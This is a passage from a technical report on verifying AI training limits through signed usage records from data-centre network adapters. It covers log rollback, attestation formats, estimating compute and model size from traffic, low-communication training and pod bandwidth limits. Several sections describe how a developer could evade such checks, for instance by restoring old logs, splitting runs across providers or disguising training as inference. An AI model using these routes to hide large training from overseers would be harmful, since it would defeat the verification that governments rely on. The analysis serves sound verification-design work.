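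Restoring an old copy of the log is harder to catch. Say the log starts at midnight and the Prover copies the card's storage at 10:00, when it holds 600 records. The Prover runs a forbidden job until 14:00 and then restores the copy. Without further protection, the card would continue with record 601, and if the Prover could also set back the clock, the four hours would disappear from the log. A counter that only increases prevents this, because it would stand at 840 when the log ended at 600. The counting program would compare the two at every start and set a warning flag if they differ.

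The program should save each record before advancing the counter. If the power fails between these steps, the log is one record ahead of the counter, which is harmless. A log that is behind the counter has lost records, whether through a fault or on purpose.

Advancing the counter every minute takes 525,600 writes a year, and flash memory wears out with repeated writes. Sample output in NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* shows about 326,000 secure writes to the card's protected storage, equal to one a minute for 227 days. This suggests that the storage can sustain that rate for months, though not necessarily for the life of the card. Advancing the counter once an hour would cause far less wear, but a Prover could then roll back up to an hour of records if it acted before the next hash was due.

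For a large data centre, the Prover could combine the hashes from all the adapters in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. With 100,000 adapters the tree has 17 levels, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The Prover publishes only the 48-byte root. To prove later that a particular adapter's hash was in the tree, it supplies the 17 neighbouring hashes up to the root, a total of 816 bytes. A tree over individual records would let the Prover reveal one record without showing the rest. The root does not prove that every adapter is in the tree, though, so the Verifier would have to request proofs for adapters from its own list.

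### How much data this makes

At one 200-byte record a minute, each adapter produces 1,440 records a day. These total 288 kilobytes, which the adapter in the sample record sends in about 20 microseconds. A fleet of 100,000 adapters produces 144 million records a day, or 28.8 gigabytes, which adds up to about 10.5 terabytes a year.

The Verifier would have to check almost 1,700 signatures per second to keep up, which an ordinary server should be able to do. Because the hash chain covers all earlier records, the card could reduce this work by signing only the latest hash each hour and leaving the signature out of the minute records. Those records would shrink to 104 bytes each, and the daily total would fall to about 15 gigabytes, so storage is not an obstacle to such a system.

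### Roles and a format for the evidence

The IETF's work on remote attestation defines several roles. The device, called the Attester, produces evidence for the Verifier, and a Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to make a decision. An Endorser vouches for the device, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the expected hashes. NVIDIA describes itself as both Endorser and Reference Value Provider for its networking products.

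Under an agreement on AI, one government might both check the records and decide how to respond, or a trusted inspector might check them and leave the decision to the governments. In either case, the Prover owns the Attester but must not be able to control what it signs.

A government might not want to depend on NVIDIA as the only Endorser. BlueField-3 can hold additional certificate chains from customers. According to the Open Compute Project's draft, an owner that issues its own certificate relies on the manufacturer's certificates when it first identifies the card, but a later theft of the manufacturer's keys would not undermine the owner's certificate. A Verifier could also issue its own certificate after inspecting a card at installation, but NVIDIA's management interface for signed measurements currently supports only the slot with NVIDIA's own chain.

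The IETF also has a format that could carry the log's latest hash. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a signed set of claims about a device. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* adapts the token to data-centre hardware and allows SPDM to carry it. Every token must include a nonce and show whether the device is in debug mode. The debug status matters because a debugging connection could let someone change a total in memory. The number of restarts and the time since the last one are optional.

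None of the profile's fifteen named claims covers traffic, but manufacturers may add up to five private claims of about 100 bytes each. The log's latest hash and sequence number take 56 bytes, so both would fit in one claim. The Verifier would then receive a single signed answer identifying both the firmware the card was running and the latest entry in its log. The IETF standard also allows one token to contain others, so a BlueField-4 could in principle include tokens from the SuperNICs it monitors. NVIDIA's documentation for BlueField-3 describes only the plain list of measurements, so the card would need new firmware for this too.

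### Authenticating the peers

Network addresses are unreliable for counting peers, so it would help if the adapters first proved their identities to each other. Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a method for this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to the proposal for a trusted processor beside each AI chip.

One version of Petrie and Aarne's design puts that processor in the network adapter. The adapter can read an accelerator's memory directly, and a data centre can replace the adapter without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon's Nitro cards already use the adapter as a security boundary between virtual machines. Petrie and Aarne's adapter would go beyond counting bytes by checking whether the work followed a rule, and it could block work that did not.

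Before a job starts, the adapters would form an encrypted cluster:

1. The operator declares which devices may send data to which others, using a unique identity for each device.
2. Each adapter's trusted processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. The processor obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the connections or from a table on the device.
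4. The processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each receiver's public key and sends it to them.
6. The receivers decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

A usage record could then count authenticated devices instead of addresses. The declaration would also show the size of a ring, which peer counts cannot show. An outside authority that approved the connections would know the size of the whole cluster before the job began and could limit bandwidth or time. It would also learn much more than it would from a count of peers.

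Each sender uses one session key for all its receivers, because AI jobs often send the same data to many machines. Someone who broke into one receiver could therefore forge messages from any device that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of the hashes of earlier messages. This scheme resembles the log's hash chain but covers the traffic itself, and lost packets would complicate the scheme.

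Encryption speed is probably not the main obstacle, since modern adapters can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second as the data passes through. Petrie and Aarne expect more difficulty from the large cloud companies' existing systems for setting up clusters, which would be costly to replace. Some network switches also add up gradients in transit. To do this with encrypted data, they would need the keys, so they would have to become trusted members of the cluster.

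The same design could supply the job label missing from the sample record. Each trusted processor generates a new session identity when its accelerator restarts and keeps a list of every source that could have contributed to its data, with the number of operations each has performed. It sends the list ahead of its outgoing data, and the receiver adds any new sources to its own list. Keeping the sources separate avoids double counting. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another that does 1,000 and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000, but a single running total would reach 5,000.

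A DPU cannot count an accelerator's operations, but it could keep the list of sources. At 16 bytes per identity, the list for 100,000 adapters would take 1.6 megabytes, and each adapter could include a hash of the list in its daily record. The list would not show a link between two jobs if the Prover saved the results of one and loaded them into the next as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose logging the amount and hash of all outside data, and requiring either an auditor's confirmation of its origin or a delay, possibly of months, before a job could use it.

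## What the totals show about a job's size and kind

If every record is accurate and no adapter is missing, the Verifier has peer counts, times and byte totals. Rules on AI, however, usually concern the number of chips in a job, the number of operations or the kind of work. Working out any of these from the totals takes arithmetic and at least one fact that the sample record leaves out.

### From peers to the size of a cluster

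As the earlier ring example showed, one adapter's peer count does not reveal the size of a cluster. The same problem arises when developers divide a training run in other ways. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, describe the main ways of dividing the work, which developers usually combine:

- Data parallelism is the arrangement in the ring example, where each group of chips has its own copy of the model, called a replica.
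- Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into consecutive stages, and each stage passes its results to the next.
- Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within a single layer among several chips.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, 32 GPUs are split across four machines, with one pipeline stage per machine. Each GPU passes its results to the GPU in the same position in the next machine, and the first and last stages also exchange a small amount of data. All other traffic stays inside the machines. If every GPU has its own network adapter, each adapter exchanges data with exactly two others.

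The Verifier can find a job's real size by joining the records of many adapters. It starts from one adapter and marks every adapter that exchanged traffic with it, then the peers of those adapters, and so on until it finds no new ones. The marked adapters form one connected group.

Peer counts alone do not show which adapters are connected, so each record would have to identify its peers, which would reveal more about the data centre than the number 18 does. The Verifier also has to know which adapters share a server. In the example with 32 GPUs, the lines form eight separate rings of four adapters, because the traffic between the rings stays inside the servers.

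Joining connected adapters can also merge separate jobs. If all the jobs in a data centre read from the same storage servers, following every connection makes the whole data centre look like one job. The Verifier could ignore connections to storage servers, or connections that carry little traffic, but a Prover could then use those connections to link the parts of a hidden run. A daily list of peers would also merge two jobs that use the same adapters one after the other, so the lists should cover shorter periods.

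### From time to a limit on operations

Once the Verifier knows how many chips took part, it can use the duration to calculate the upper limit on operations described earlier:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds

Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). They can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Real jobs perform fewer because the chips spend time waiting for data, memory and each other. At 40% of the peak, which engineers call 40% utilisation, the job performs about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold of 10²⁵, but at 38% it would fall just below.

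Forty percent is a reasonable guess for utilisation in a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, assumes that an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in such a run, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. But utilisation varies between jobs. In production traces of five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, Li and colleagues found that communication took up as much as 20% of each training step for one model and 55% for another.

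The limit is therefore useful mainly for showing that a Prover's job stayed below a threshold. With 10,000 such chips, a job needs at least 11.6 days in 16-bit arithmetic to reach the European threshold, or about half that in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, the 16-bit job would take about 29 days. To judge a job between those lengths, the Verifier would need evidence about utilisation, which a network adapter does not measure.

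### From bytes to operations

Byte totals seem to get around this, because the replicas exchange gradients only after doing some work. The earlier ring formula shows how much each replica sends.

Each of the *N* replicas cuts its gradient of *S* bytes into *N* pieces. It passes on *N* − 1 pieces while the ring adds them up, and another *N* − 1 while the finished sums go round to everyone:

bytes sent per replica = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*

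With eight replicas this is 1.75*S*, and with a thousand it is 1.998*S*. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the gradient.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the size of the gradient from the traffic it causes, which also depends on how the software divides the work and combines the gradients.

For plain data-parallel training with one exchange per step, the Verifier can calculate the number of operations from the number of bytes as follows. Let *P* be the number of weights, *s* the bytes per value and *B* the number of tokens the whole job processes per step.

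1. With many replicas, each one sends about 2*Ps* bytes per step.
2. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, two to process the token and four to work out the gradient. One step therefore takes about 6*PB* operations.
3. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives 3*B*/*s* operations for each byte that a replica sends.

Over the whole job, this becomes:

operations ≈ 3 × bytes sent per replica × tokens per step ÷ bytes per value

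The calculation no longer includes the number of weights, so the Verifier does not need to know the model's size. It does need the number of tokens per step, or batch size, which the adapter cannot measure.

Take the sample record, in which one adapter sent 1.05 × 10¹⁵ bytes in a day. Suppose that a replica fills one server with eight such adapters, so that it sent 8.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, all of it gradients with two bytes per value. The result depends heavily on the batch size:

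| Tokens per step | Estimated operations by the whole job |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 4 million | 5.0 × 10²² |
| 16 million | 2.0 × 10²³ |

Using four bytes per gradient value would halve these figures. If a central server or network switch, rather than a ring of replicas, adds up the gradients, each replica sends its gradient once instead of almost twice, so the same number of bytes implies almost twice as many operations.

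The duration can rule out some of these possibilities. If the job used 1,800 chips for 19.5 hours, it could have performed at most 1.3 × 10²³ operations, so the batch cannot have had 16 million tokens. Using the formula this way also lets the Verifier work out things that the Prover may want to keep secret.

### How well the byte formula fits real training

Li and colleagues tested how predictable training traffic is by calculating it for GPT-style models with 39 billion to 145 billion weights and comparing the results with measurements from one training step. The calculated volumes closely matched the measured ones. How the developer divides the work determines which GPUs exchange data, and the model's design determines how much.

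However, much of the predictable traffic would never reach an adapter. In all their experiments, tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the bytes. Tarraga-Moreno, Escudero-Sahuquillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Intra-Node Communication in HPC Systems and Datacenters* that tensor parallelism works best within one server because the chips exchange results so often. Pipeline stages communicate less and can sit in different servers. If all the tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink, the adapters in such a run carry less than 1% of the total. If the developer spreads the tensor-parallel calculations over several servers, the adapters' totals could rise a hundredfold for the same model and number of operations.

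Pipeline traffic causes a similar but smaller problem. It crosses the adapter along with the gradients but grows with the number of tokens, so a Verifier that treats every byte as part of a gradient will get the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues calculate the traffic from a full description of the job, including the number and width of the layers, the batch size and the division of work. A Verifier would also have to work backwards from the traffic, which many different jobs could have produced. More realistically, the Prover could declare those details and the Verifier could check whether they lead to the recorded totals. A mismatch would reveal a mistake or a lie, but a match would show only that the declared job is one of those that could have produced the totals.

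Traffic is harder to predict for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, often on different chips. The model chooses the experts while it runs, so nobody can calculate the traffic between two particular chips in advance. But Li and colleagues found that each expert layer causes four exchanges per batch during training, and that the first determines the other three. When a chip sends tokens to experts on other chips, the results come back along the same routes, and the gradients later repeat both trips. An adapter's bytes sent and bytes received for this traffic should therefore be about equal, even though neither figure is predictable.

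Timing would add information that totals lose. GPT-style training alternates between bursts of calculation and communication in a pattern that repeats every step. But a step of a large run may take only a few seconds. Scher and Thiergart estimate 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. A one-minute record would add up nearly ten such steps, so its total would not show the pattern.

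### Training that communicates less

In all these examples, the replicas exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method from Google DeepMind, drops that requirement:

1. All replicas start with the same weights.
2. Each replica trains by itself for *H* steps on its own portion of the data.
3. Each replica calculates how far its weights have moved and shares the difference.
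4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update a common set of weights.
5. The replicas copy the common weights and start again.

The difference is as large as a gradient, but the replicas exchange it only once every *H* steps, so the total traffic between them falls by a factor of *H*.

The exchange still causes a large burst, since the whole model crosses the network at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Streaming DiLoCo, that avoids the burst by splitting the model into fragments and exchanging them at different steps. The paper's own version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets replicas train without waiting for each other. Each replica sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer, which combines whatever has arrived and returns the result while training continues.

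In their experiments, they split the model into 24 fragments and exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps. A model with 5 billion weights, trained this way on a trillion tokens, scored an average of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. On a smaller model, they also compressed the differences from 16 bits per value to 4 before combining them, which raised the model's error on held-out data by only 0.09%. Compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%. Exchanging data a twenty-fourth as often, with a quarter of the bits, reduces the traffic by a factor of 96.

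The byte formula now needs two changes. The number of steps between exchanges multiplies the result, and the bytes per value become those that the replicas actually send after compression:

operations ≈ 3 × bytes sent per replica × tokens per step × steps between exchanges ÷ bytes per value sent

Here is what one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) sent per replica could mean for a job with 4 million tokens per step:

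| Steps between exchanges | Bits per value | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 16 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 24 | 4 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 500 | 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The same byte total could therefore come from a modest job or from one above the European threshold. The last row is an extrapolation. Scher and Thiergart report that 500 steps matched ordinary training in an early experiment, but the model had only 150 million weights. In a later experiment with a model of 1.1 billion weights, 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and 500 steps were worse still.

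*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the replicas of INTELLECT-1, a model that a startup trained across continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Most one-minute records from such a run would contain no exchange between sites. Kryś and colleagues add that a developer could delay the exchanges further to hide any regular pattern. Models trained this way had performed worse than others of similar size, though it was unclear whether the method was the cause.

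*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a more recent trial by Google, which has far greater resources. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, while ordinary data-parallel training needed 198.

The proposal that Ansari reported would limit communication outside an authorised group of chips to 1 gigabyte per second. If each of Google's four regions had been an authorised group, the training run could have stayed within that limit, because five gigabits per second is about 0.6 gigabytes per second.

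The savings apply only to traffic between replicas. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each replica is an ordinary data-parallel job on many chips, so its adapters still carry heavy traffic within the site. A Verifier would see several busy clusters with little traffic between them. Even after joining the peer lists, the Verifier might not be able to tell that the clusters are part of one job, because the replicas normally communicate only with the syncer, which runs on servers without accelerators. If the agreement covers only AI servers, or if the Verifier ignores connections to shared services, a run at eight sites looks like eight unrelated jobs.

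The limit from time is more reliable. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power but doesn't reduce how much they need. Eight sites with 2,000 chips each have the same combined limit as one site with 16,000, however little they communicate. But it's hard to know which sites to add together. A developer could rent them from different cloud providers so that each stays below a reporting threshold, a tactic Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. They think data volumes and network addresses might expose it, but only if the providers share information.

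Ansari writes that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier training runs might stop being physically detectable within a decade, which would remove a basic premise of regulating AI through its computing power. Google's trial makes that more plausible, but its model had 12 billion weights, far fewer than Llama 3.1's 405 billion.

### Telling training from inference

Some proposed rules would restrict training but allow inference, which means running a finished model to answer queries. Training usually produces far more traffic than a chatbot does because of gradients, but a model spread over several servers also produces traffic between them when it answers. Byte totals could be misleading for mixture-of-experts models, for example. Training these models takes four exchanges per expert layer, two while the model processes tokens and two while it works out gradients. Inference needs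 only the first two, so it produces half as much of this traffic per token, but it also needs only a third of the operations per token. If the chips were equally busy, inference would process three times as many tokens per second as training and send one and a half times as much expert traffic. Inference often keeps chips less busy than training does, so it could send either more or less expert traffic per second.

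No published experiment appears to have tested whether adapter totals alone can distinguish training from inference. The closest evidence comes from measurements of the accelerators.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected readings that Nvidia's GPUs already provide. They recorded nine signals once per second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server. The data came from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulations and video processing, on nine GPU models. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise which runs were training.

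Over the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. The disguises included changing how busy the chip appeared, imitating other kinds of work and mixing training with inference. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family out of its training data and then tested it on that family. It was right 95.2% of the time on average for disguises designed without knowledge of the classifier. For the hardest ones, whose designers had studied an earlier version of it, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

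The classifier also labelled about 3% of permitted work as training, which would be a serious problem if violations were rare. If ten of 10,000 jobs were forbidden, a Verifier could expect about 300 false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed violations but cannot reduce both that way.

Rahman and Tajdari's results also depend on readings that have not been falsified, so they call for tamper-resistant counters and signed telemetry. A DPU could not supply these just by signing what the server sends it.

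In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the GPU's own readings. They sampled the current 10 million times per second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, using 17 AI models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

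Much of the evidence came from the brief step in training when the GPU updates the weights after computing the gradient. During this step, the GPU spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, and its power draw drops for a moment. This drop doesn't happen in the same way during inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised with four strategies. They left each strategy in turn out of the classifier's training data and tested whether the classifier could still detect it. The classifier detected at least 99% of the recordings for three strategies, but only 48% to 88%, depending on the model, for the fourth, which mixed small updates with a large amount of inference. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a Prover would need more chips or more time to get the same result.

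Neither experiment tested adapter totals. Rahman and Tajdari used servers with at most eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one GPU, so neither involved training across a scale-out network. Both classifiers relied heavily on power, which a usage record does not contain, and on changes within seconds, which a total for a minute or a day does not show. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier for usage records would perform. An experiment would be needed to confirm it, but such a classifier would probably do well at separating ordinary large-scale training from a small model that answers questions, and much worse against a Prover that deliberately shaped its traffic.

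The line between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and the developer uses the best ones to improve it. Most of the computing can go into producing those answers, with only occasional updates to the weights. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about models that write training data for other models. Even a perfect classifier would label most of that work as inference.

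### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

A rule could avoid the classification problem by making large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into the nearly isolated groups of 128 chips described earlier, which they call pods.

The estimate of a possible limit uses Llama 3.1 405B, whose gradient has 405 billion values of two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes. A pod takes 6.2 seconds to process its share of a training step, so it would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second to keep up. For inference, the estimate uses a reported speed of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which makes 40,000 tokens per second for a pod. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less than training would need.

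They then allow for low-communication training. They assume that a developer could exchange data a hundredth as often and compress it a hundredfold, and they set the limit about 100 times below what would still be needed:

| Traffic into or out of one pod | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients in ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Gradients after a 10,000-fold reduction | 13.1 megabytes per second |
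| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Input tokens for inference | 85 kilobytes per second |

Scher and Thiergart call this limit an illustration rather than a final figure, but it holds up against the newer methods. The 0.84 gigabits per second in Google's simulation is 105 megabytes per second, or 840 times the suggested limit. At that limit, a 4-bit update for a model the size of Llama 3.1 would be about 200 gigabytes and take almost 19 days to leave the pod. Even with 500 steps between exchanges, the pod would finish training for the next update in only 52 minutes.

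Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth than exchanging gradients, because the pods pass on only the intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that claim to be doing inference but together train one very deep model. With 5,000 values per token at 16 bits each, the bandwidth limit would allow 12.5 tokens per second. If the developer could send a hundredth as much data per token, the rate would rise to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1.

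However, inference can need more bandwidth than the estimate of 85 kilobytes per second, which counts only bare tokens. Services often send answers one token at a time, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the packaging around each token takes up roughly 200 bytes. A pod that writes 8,000 tokens per second, the output speed that Scher and Thiergart's figures imply, would send 1.6 megabytes per second, 13 times the limit. The operator could send bare tokens out of the pod and package them elsewhere, but would have to redesign the service to do so. Images and video would need far more bandwidth, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to accommodate them.

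Loading a model is also difficult, because bringing Llama 3.1 into a pod at 125 kilobytes per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. A Prover could use the fast connection to exchange updates, but at 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would train separately for almost 28,000 steps between connections, far more than the 500 in the experiments above.

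Signed byte totals would suit this rule well because the Verifier could compare them directly with the limit, without knowing the batch size or training method. A connection of 125 kilobytes per second can carry at most 10.8 gigabytes per day in each direction. A pod that loads a new model receives hundreds of gigabytes but doesn't need to send that much, whereas a pod in a distributed training run has to send out its updates. The Verifier could therefore allow a large total for bytes received on days when the fast connection is open and still limit bytes sent to 10.8 gigabytes.

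As with any limit on traffic between groups, this requires adapters at the pod's boundary or separate totals for internal and external traffic.

The records would not enforce the limit either. Scher and Thiergart rely on special network equipment, inspections and cameras to do that. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage to block radio signals from hidden transmitters. They think the whole arrangement could be ready in less than two years. An operator could easily undo it by changing the network equipment, so it would work only as long as the inspections continued.

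Even a perfectly isolated pod can train a model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 128 chips would take about six years to reach the European threshold. Chips ten times as fast would take a little over seven months. The permitted pod size would therefore have to shrink as chips improve, but operators serving larger models would want it to grow.

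## What the records reveal without any content

A Verifier also learns about the Prover's business from the calculations it uses to check a rule. To check a compute threshold, it estimates how many chips worked on a job and for how long, which a competitor would also like to know. The Verifier may be a rival government with AI companies of its own, and anyone who stole the Verifier's files would have the records too.

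Cloud companies faced a similar problem long before anyone proposed usage records for AI. In November 2011, Google published 29 days of records from a cluster of about 11,000 computers so that academics could study how it scheduled work. The records contained very little personal information, but Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein, in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, describe other risks of publishing such data. It could expose prototypes of unreleased products, which may run on the same machines as other work. A rival that knew which components Google used could bid up their price. Performance figures also give competitors a target. Google announced that it had completed a standard sorting test in 68 seconds, and a year later Yahoo had roughly matched it. Reiss and colleagues considered the total size of a company's computing resources even more sensitive than details of its machines.

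AI companies have similar concerns. The company that gave Li and colleagues their production traces let them publish how long each training step took, but not the names of the models.

### Reading a job's layout from its traffic

The way a developer divides a model among chips affects how fast it trains, so a company may want to keep the layout secret. Someone with a record of every network flow can often work it out. Each flow record needs only a time, two endpoints and a size. The analysis goes roughly like this:

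1. Group the devices into jobs, by joining those that exchange data or share a server.
2. Find the boundaries of the training steps from the pauses between bursts of traffic.
3. Separate the kinds of traffic. Pipeline stages keep passing on results of the same size, while gradients travel in pieces of various sizes.
4. Combine these results into a timeline of when each device was calculating and when it was communicating.

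The operators of one large training platform have used a system of this kind since October 2024 to find performance problems. The system distinguished data parallelism from pipeline parallelism without error in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, using one minute of flow records. Its timelines were accurate to within 0.3%.

A usage record doesn't list endpoints, but per-second byte counts can reveal much of the same information. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system at Alibaba Cloud, which rents out GPUs and avoids looking inside its customers' software for privacy reasons. To check the network efficiently, Alibaba needs to know which adapters in a job communicate with each other. The system infers this from the number of GPUs in the job and each adapter's throughput, measured once per second.

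Because all replicas do the same work, adapters in the same position in different replicas have bursts with the same rhythm. The system converts each adapter's throughput into a set of frequencies and groups adapters with similar frequencies. It requires the groups to be about equal in size and never puts two adapters from one server in the same group.

Suppose a job has 512 GPUs with one adapter each, and the adapters fall into 64 groups of eight. The job then has eight replicas of 64 GPUs. Within each replica, the order of the bursts shows the order of the pipeline stages, because the first stage's burst always comes before the second's.

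The evidence that these layouts are correct is indirect. Over six months, the system found 4,816 network failures, and 98.2% of its detections were correct. That would be difficult if the layouts were badly wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a customer is only debugging or divides the work in an unfamiliar way. A Prover could presumably cause such failures on purpose.

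### From gradient traffic to the size of the model

Once the Verifier knows how long a step takes and which adapters belong to a replica, it can calculate the size of the model. Say that each replica fills one server with eight adapters, and each adapter sends 35 gigabytes of gradient traffic per step:

1. The eight adapters together send 280 gigabytes.
2. In a ring with many replicas, each replica sends almost twice the size of its gradient, so the gradient is about 140 gigabytes.
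3. At two bytes per value, 140 gigabytes holds 70 billion values. There is one value for each weight, so the model has about 70 billion weights.

If the developer used four bytes per value, the same traffic would mean 35 billion weights. Pipeline traffic could also make the estimate far too high. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) measured communication while training a 175-billion-weight model on 32 servers of a Japanese cluster. On the GPU they examined, transfers between pipeline stages took 91% of the communication time, and averaging the gradients took less than 4%. These are shares of time, not bytes, so they give only a rough idea of the possible error.

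A total for the whole job reveals much less, because very different models can produce the same figure:

| Weights | Steps | Bytes sent per replica |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 500,000 | 14 petabytes |
| 70 billion | 50,000 | 14 petabytes |
| 700 billion | 5,000 | 14 petabytes |

The total gives the number of weights multiplied by the number of steps, but neither number by itself. This is the main argument for records that cover long periods. The Prover can report an exact total without revealing the model's size, provided the Verifier cannot find out how long a step takes.

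A series of exact one-minute totals could still reveal the traffic per step. Konishi and colleagues note that their own 60-second readings smooth out the bursts within a step. But with the 6.2-second steps estimated for Llama 3.1, some minutes contain ten bursts and others nine. An adapter that sends 35 gigabytes per step would then report 350 gigabytes for some minutes and 315 for others. The difference is the traffic of a single step, and the proportion of nine-burst to ten-burst minutes gives the step time. Reiss and colleagues warn of a similar problem with rounded times, because how often a value crosses a rounding boundary helps an outsider estimate its average.

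This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes short, regular bursts. If the software spread the exchange evenly over each step, every minute would look about the same. Longer steps, however, would make the calculation easier. Liu and colleagues give about 30 seconds as a typical step on Alibaba's cloud, so a minute would contain only about two. A daily total is much safer because it covers almost 14,000 steps of 6.2 seconds. One step more or less changes it by 0.007%, a difference that ordinary retransmissions would hide.

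Even without byte counts, the Verifier can roughly estimate the model's size from the amount of computation. The earlier job with 10,000 chips performed about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer trained on 20 tokens per weight, the model has about 290 billion weights. If it trained on 200, which makes sense for a smaller model that will serve many customers, the model has about 93 billion. Long periods therefore hide the model's exact size better than its approximate size.

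### What the other fields give away

Storage traffic, like gradient traffic, depends on the size of the model. Each server in the cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe has eight adapters for traffic between GPUs and two for storage. The designers expected a training run for a model with 70 billion weights to write several terabytes of saved copies every hour. Hourly records from the storage adapters would show the size of those copies. A Verifier that knew how many bytes the developer saves per weight could then calculate the size of the model without looking at gradients.

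The storage adapters also receive the training data. If a text-only job loaded 60 terabytes, as in the earlier TPU pod example, the Verifier could infer that it had processed about 15 trillion tokens, a number many developers keep secret. The estimate is much less certain if the data includes images or the job loads the same text more than once.

The peer count reveals less, but it could indicate a change in the type of model. In a 512-GPU job of the kind above, each adapter communicates with only nine others. A mixture-of-experts model may need many more connections. If a company's peer counts rose sharply from one job to the next, a competitor might guess that the company had switched to such a model.

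Start and end times can reveal a company's schedule. Konishi and colleagues observed a project that adapted two existing language models for medical use between December 2024 and March 2025. From mid-January to early March, the team regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 servers, mostly to continue the models' general training. From mid-February, it started more and more jobs on 3 to 16 servers, probably to fine-tune the models for specific tasks. A competitor who knew only the size and start date of each job could have guessed that the main training was ending and that a release might be near.

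The end of a job is harder to interpret. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of the GPU time in that project, because developers often set a generous limit and stop the job when the model no longer improves or the run seems unproductive. A long job that ends early could therefore be a success or a failure. The jobs that follow would help to tell which, since several medium-sized ones suggest fine-tuning, while another as large as the first suggests a second attempt.

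Interruptions also reveal how reliable the Prover's equipment is. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large training job at ByteDance can have two faults per day on average, some of which stop it for hours. *Mycroft* (2025) cites a report from Meta of more than 105 restarts, an average of 1.25 incidents per day. If a new record began at every restart, a cloud provider's rivals could calculate its failure rate. A one-hour stop might still be visible in a daily total, which it lowers by about 4%, but it lowers a monthly total by only 0.14%.

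The adapter's identity links records that would reveal less separately, even though it contains no business information itself. In a cloud, the adapter DPU-7F3A-0192 might serve one customer in November and another in December. Someone who knew about the first customer's booking would learn where that adapter is, and could then recognise the second customer's work on the same machine. Identities that follow the order of the racks would make this worse, because a few known adapters would reveal the positions of many others. But the Prover can't leave the identity out, because the Verifier needs it to notice a missing adapter.

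### Finding the customer behind a pseudonym

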